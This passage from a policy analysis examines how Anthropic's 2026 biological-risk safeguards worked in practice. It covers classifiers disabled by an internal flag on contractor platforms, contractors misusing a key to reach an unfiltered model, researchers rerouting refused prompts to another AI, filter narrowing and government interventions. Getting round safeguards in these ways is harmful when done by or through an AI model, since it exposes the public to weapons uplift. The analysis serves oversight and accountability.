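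The critics are right about the impression, since people inside the company admit it. Whether Anthropic broke a promise is less clear, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and followed its own procedures when it did. People who took a job there or supported the company because of the promise won't find much comfort in that distinction.

Anthropic did at least announce the change before it had a model that required a pause. Mowshowitz gives it credit for this and thinks a quiet revision just before a release would have been much worse. Still, its leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. An advance commitment is supposed to hold when it is about to become hard to keep, but Anthropic changed this one once it could see that point approaching.

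### Whether expert judgment does better

Under the new policy, a verdict of "crossed" has much milder consequences for Anthropic. Karnofsky expected this to make honesty easier, because a Risk Report only has to describe the risk and doesn't have to prove that the company has met a standard. Some evidence supports him. Four months after rewriting the policy, Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers. In his review of the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

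But even without the penalty, a company still has a commercial interest in releasing a model. The pressure moves to the next question, whether the benefits justify the risk, and outsiders have even less to check that answer against. Mowshowitz noticed that in several places Anthropic effectively concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Until July, all staff with regular clearance could read the fully unredacted report, but now the company only has to show it to 200 or more employees. Anthropic says it made the change because the material is sensitive and the company has grown, but the change leaves fewer people able to object.

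Without a fixed line, a gradual change is also easier to miss. Painter, of METR, warned in February of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Three successive verdicts of "not crossed", each on a somewhat stronger model, roughly fit that description, but an outsider would see the same thing if all three verdicts were correct.

Mowshowitz observed that companies now mix tripwires with expert judgment, departing from their published thresholds in both directions. He accepts that they must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants much stronger reasons for a change than companies now require, especially when a decision is pending.

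Anthropic's departures from its own rules track fairly closely how burdensome the response would be. It did more than its thresholds required when the response was adding filters to a model it could still sell, as with Opus 4 in 2025 and Mythos 5 in 2026. It relaxed its requirements when keeping them would have meant protecting its models against its own skilled insiders or stopping development. These are only a few cases at one company, and each change had a respectable argument behind it. But the pattern held under both the strict policy and the flexible one, which suggests that how burdensome the response is affects a company's behaviour more than whether it uses tripwires or expert judgment.

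## From verdict to action: safeguards, pauses and government orders

A verdict protects people only if someone acts on it. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, it announced the safeguards it had promised, but some of them didn't reach a large group of users for almost a year. Anthropic and the US government have also taken drastic measures for reasons other than a biological verdict.

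### The filters that didn't run

The ASL-3 plan Anthropic published in 2025 had several layers of safeguards. Classifiers would block dangerous exchanges as they happened, and offline monitoring would look for any they missed. The company would also control who got access, pay people who reported jailbreaks, and respond quickly to new ones.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers, from May 2025 until April 2026. According to Constantin, roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1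 covers. It thinks an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with one of these vendors.

The blocking failed because traffic from the platforms carried a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Layers of protection should back each other up, but with logging off, no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer who could have noticed that the blocking had failed.

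Anthropic works hard to find jailbreaks, and Mowshowitz notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has been much better at finding new ones than the company's other sources. But attacking a filter reveals nothing about traffic that never reaches it. Mowshowitz says that if he heard someone had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them instead.

Constantin doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. That April, an outsider tipped off the company about a different failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of those models, Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained that failure within 90 minutes of learning about it.

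To find out whether anyone had misused the larger gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

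This is fairly reassuring about the 62, assuming Sonnet 5 didn't miss much. It is less reassuring about the red-teaming transcripts, which is where an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would have left traces. If a share p of those transcripts were real misuse, the chance of finding none in a random 30 would be

(1 − p)^30

If about 9.5% of the 378 transcripts were bad, the sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them, so it can't confidently rule out around 35 bad transcripts. There is no sign that there were any. Reading all 378 might not have settled the question either, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for what an attacker would ask for.

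Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open. The company had rated the risk as very low and now says it was low. (The correction presumably concerns known weapons, since the February rating for novel weapons was already low.) It admits that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also now thinks other undiscovered failures of this kind are more likely than it did before, which Mowshowitz considers the right thing to worry about.

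Anthropic had already made the promise, reached a verdict and announced the response, so a better tripwire would not have prevented this. The company lacked a check that the filters covered everyone. Its experts did no better in February, when they assessed the risk without considering one of the places where people used the models. Outsiders couldn't have found the gap, so they depended on Anthropic to look for it and admit it.

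### Scientists who asked for help

Capability tests can't show whether anyone is trying to misuse a model. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, provides some evidence about this. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories.

In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help writing a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* adds that Anthropic later found the researchers were using a third-party platform to get around its regional restrictions. The platform automatically sent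 any prompt that Claude refused to another AI model.

It is hard to know what these researchers intended. Scientists also do gain-of-function work to develop vaccines and treatments, and someone planning a secret attack doesn't usually apply for a grant, though a state could fund weapons research that way. Evading regional restrictions is suspicious, but people who just want to use the product often do it too. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says scientists used the models to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic claimed only that the work could have supported weapons development.

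The cases also provide little evidence about uplift from the strongest models. Anthropic says the people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have deterred people. But those models were also available for only part of the period, and Anthropic could have missed some misuse.

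The automatic rerouting is probably the most important detail for policy. If a refusal from Claude sends the question to another company's model, Anthropic's filter protects people only to the extent that the other model is weaker or also refuses. This is the collective-action problem Anthropic described when it rewrote its policy, but here it arises with a single prompt.

Anthropic says it used what it learned from the cases to strengthen its safeguards, and that it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 required this, because both concern what a model can do, not how many people try to misuse it. Evidence of attempts is most useful for estimating overall risk. For example, it could help analysts improve on the guess, in Anthropic's August calculation, that any one threat actor has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop a novel weapon.

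### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic acted on capability evidence with Fable 5, but went well beyond what its thresholds required. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. It had judged that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and it didn't yet have a filter to reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built one.

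Dangerous and useful work can look the same, which makes them difficult to separate. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter can assess the question but has no direct access to the purpose behind it, and Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

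When the classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. At first, Anthropic didn't always tell users about the switch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that by June 11 the company had agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests. This matters particularly for researchers, who may trust an answer too much if they don't know that a weaker model wrote it.

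In August Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the changes reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People can now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors can use it for more of their clinical work.

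Professional researchers gained much less. The filter still catches requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said in August that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It promised researchers access through programmes for trusted users. One of these, the Life Sciences Verification Program, now offers verified professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

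The 85% figure measures convenience, but safety depends partly on how many dangerous questions get past the new filter. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no rate. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the company built a more accurate filter, accepted more risk in exchange for fewer complaints, or, quite possibly, did some of both.

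Nobody had written down in advance how broad the filter should be in June or what would justify narrowing it in August. I think starting broad was still right, because a company can relax a filter later but can't take back advice it has already given. But most of the burden fell on biologists, and a company has less reason to ask how much research a safeguard is delaying when the burden falls mainly on other people.

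### A pause without a trigger

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

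Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay didn't result from a biological risk assessment either, because Anthropic had decided earlier that month that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

Biology seems to have played a fairly small part. Amodei's reasons for delaying training were security and alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Better security would make it harder to steal a model that could help with weapons, but it would also reduce many other dangers. The release pause is more closely tied to biology, since the filters against misuse include the biological classifiers. But the filters also have to stop other kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, so the pause is weak evidence of what the company would do about a biological danger alone.

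Even so, this pause is the best evidence that companies sometimes take precautions that require sacrifice. Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its implied commitment to do so. Stricter thresholds might not have led to the pause, because the company's models hadn't crossed a new one.

The delay may set Anthropic back less than it appears to, because the company had released its 5.2 models only weeks before and smaller-scale research continued. Six weeks of security work could still be valuable. But the delay applies only to Anthropic, so if its rivals carry on, everyone else gains little extra time to prepare.

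The release pause also has no clear end, because filters can always improve and the company will decide when they have improved enough. If it resumes releases in the spring, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it solved the problem or no longer wanted to wait.

### Ninety minutes' notice

The US government's intervention over Fable was much more abrupt. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials came to fear that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to attack computer systems. They raised these concerns in informal talks, then the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. The company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them.

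This was expert judgment, or at least official judgment, with almost no structure. Anthropic had no published threshold showing what would trigger such a demand or what it had to do to get the model back. Unlike many emergency measures, the demand worked quickly and officials could reverse it. But outsiders have no good way to tell whether it prevented serious harm or was a false alarm.

SecureBio worries that officials would improvise in the same way if a model became dangerously capable in biology. It thinks the mistakes would be worse, because biological risk is harder to observe and measure. In cybersecurity, a model can find a weakness, write the attack and run it, so testers can watch the whole process. A biological attack still requires someone to get materials and do the laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to appear gradually, as increasing uplift, with no obvious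 threshold.

It recommends that the government prepare by giving independent evaluators proper access to models, standardising biological tests so that scores are comparable, and keeping advanced biological abilities away from unverified users by default. Developers that submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio is itself an evaluator and would benefit from some of these measures, but the recommendations are sensible and fit the problems outside reviewers had with the evidence on Mythos 5.1.

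SecureBio accepts that even with better tests, policymakers would have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold, what should follow, and whether some abilities call for firm limits on access.

The need for laboratory work can also give officials more time to think, an advantage that SecureBio doesn't discuss. An attacker may need weeks or months to use a model's help, while a cyberattack can start at once, so officials who learned of a biological danger would often have longer than 90 minutes. They couldn't retrieve instructions that the model had already given out, though, so the extra time would be most useful if they acted before a release.

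### What the laws require

The laws written specifically for frontier AI are much more predictable than the Commerce Department's demand, but they mostly leave the hard decisions to the developers. Three sets of rules matter most here:

| Rules | Who sets the capability threshold | What the developer must do | Who can order action |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model |
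| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The developer | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer, for risks that the code lists | Define risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk; go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

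SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. In their frameworks, these companies must explain how they define and assess the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests to use for them.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as one in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. This threshold is much lower than the one in Anthropic's policy, so an attack that killed several hundred people would count under California's definition but might not under the company's.

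The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The final law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The EU's rules go furthest. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, set risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, and say which safeguards each tier needs. This is a legal version of the if-then commitment, though the company still sets the conditions that trigger safeguards. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August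 2026, and it is the only authority under these three sets of rules that can order a company to withdraw a model.

Making a company follow its own framework is useful, but the company can change the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Anthropic gave its revision of CB-2 a single line in a version history, so this requirement would be an improvement if the threshold was in the document the law covers. Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

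The reporting rules have a similar weakness. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for federal law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident that closely resemble California's: theft or malicious modification of a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The gap in Anthropic's own filters doesn't fit any of these, so under this definition a company could leave 50,000 people with unfiltered access for eleven months without having to report it.

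The same proposals include several ways to give a US government agency the power to stop unsafe models. Developers would have to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review them. The agency could step in if a developer failed to meet these requirements, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked the time or access to do the job, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

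Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court and might be barred from relying on its own assessment of the risk. A court could fast-track an urgent case, or the agency could issue a temporary order that lapsed unless a court upheld it. These limits would rule out most demands like the one over Fable, which is presumably part of why they appeal to Anthropic.

This would combine a tripwire with expert judgment. The law would set out the consequences in advance, but an evaluator's overall opinion, rather than a particular test score, would trigger them. Much would depend on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. But if the agency can't act on its own assessment, it can't correct an evaluator who misses the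 danger.
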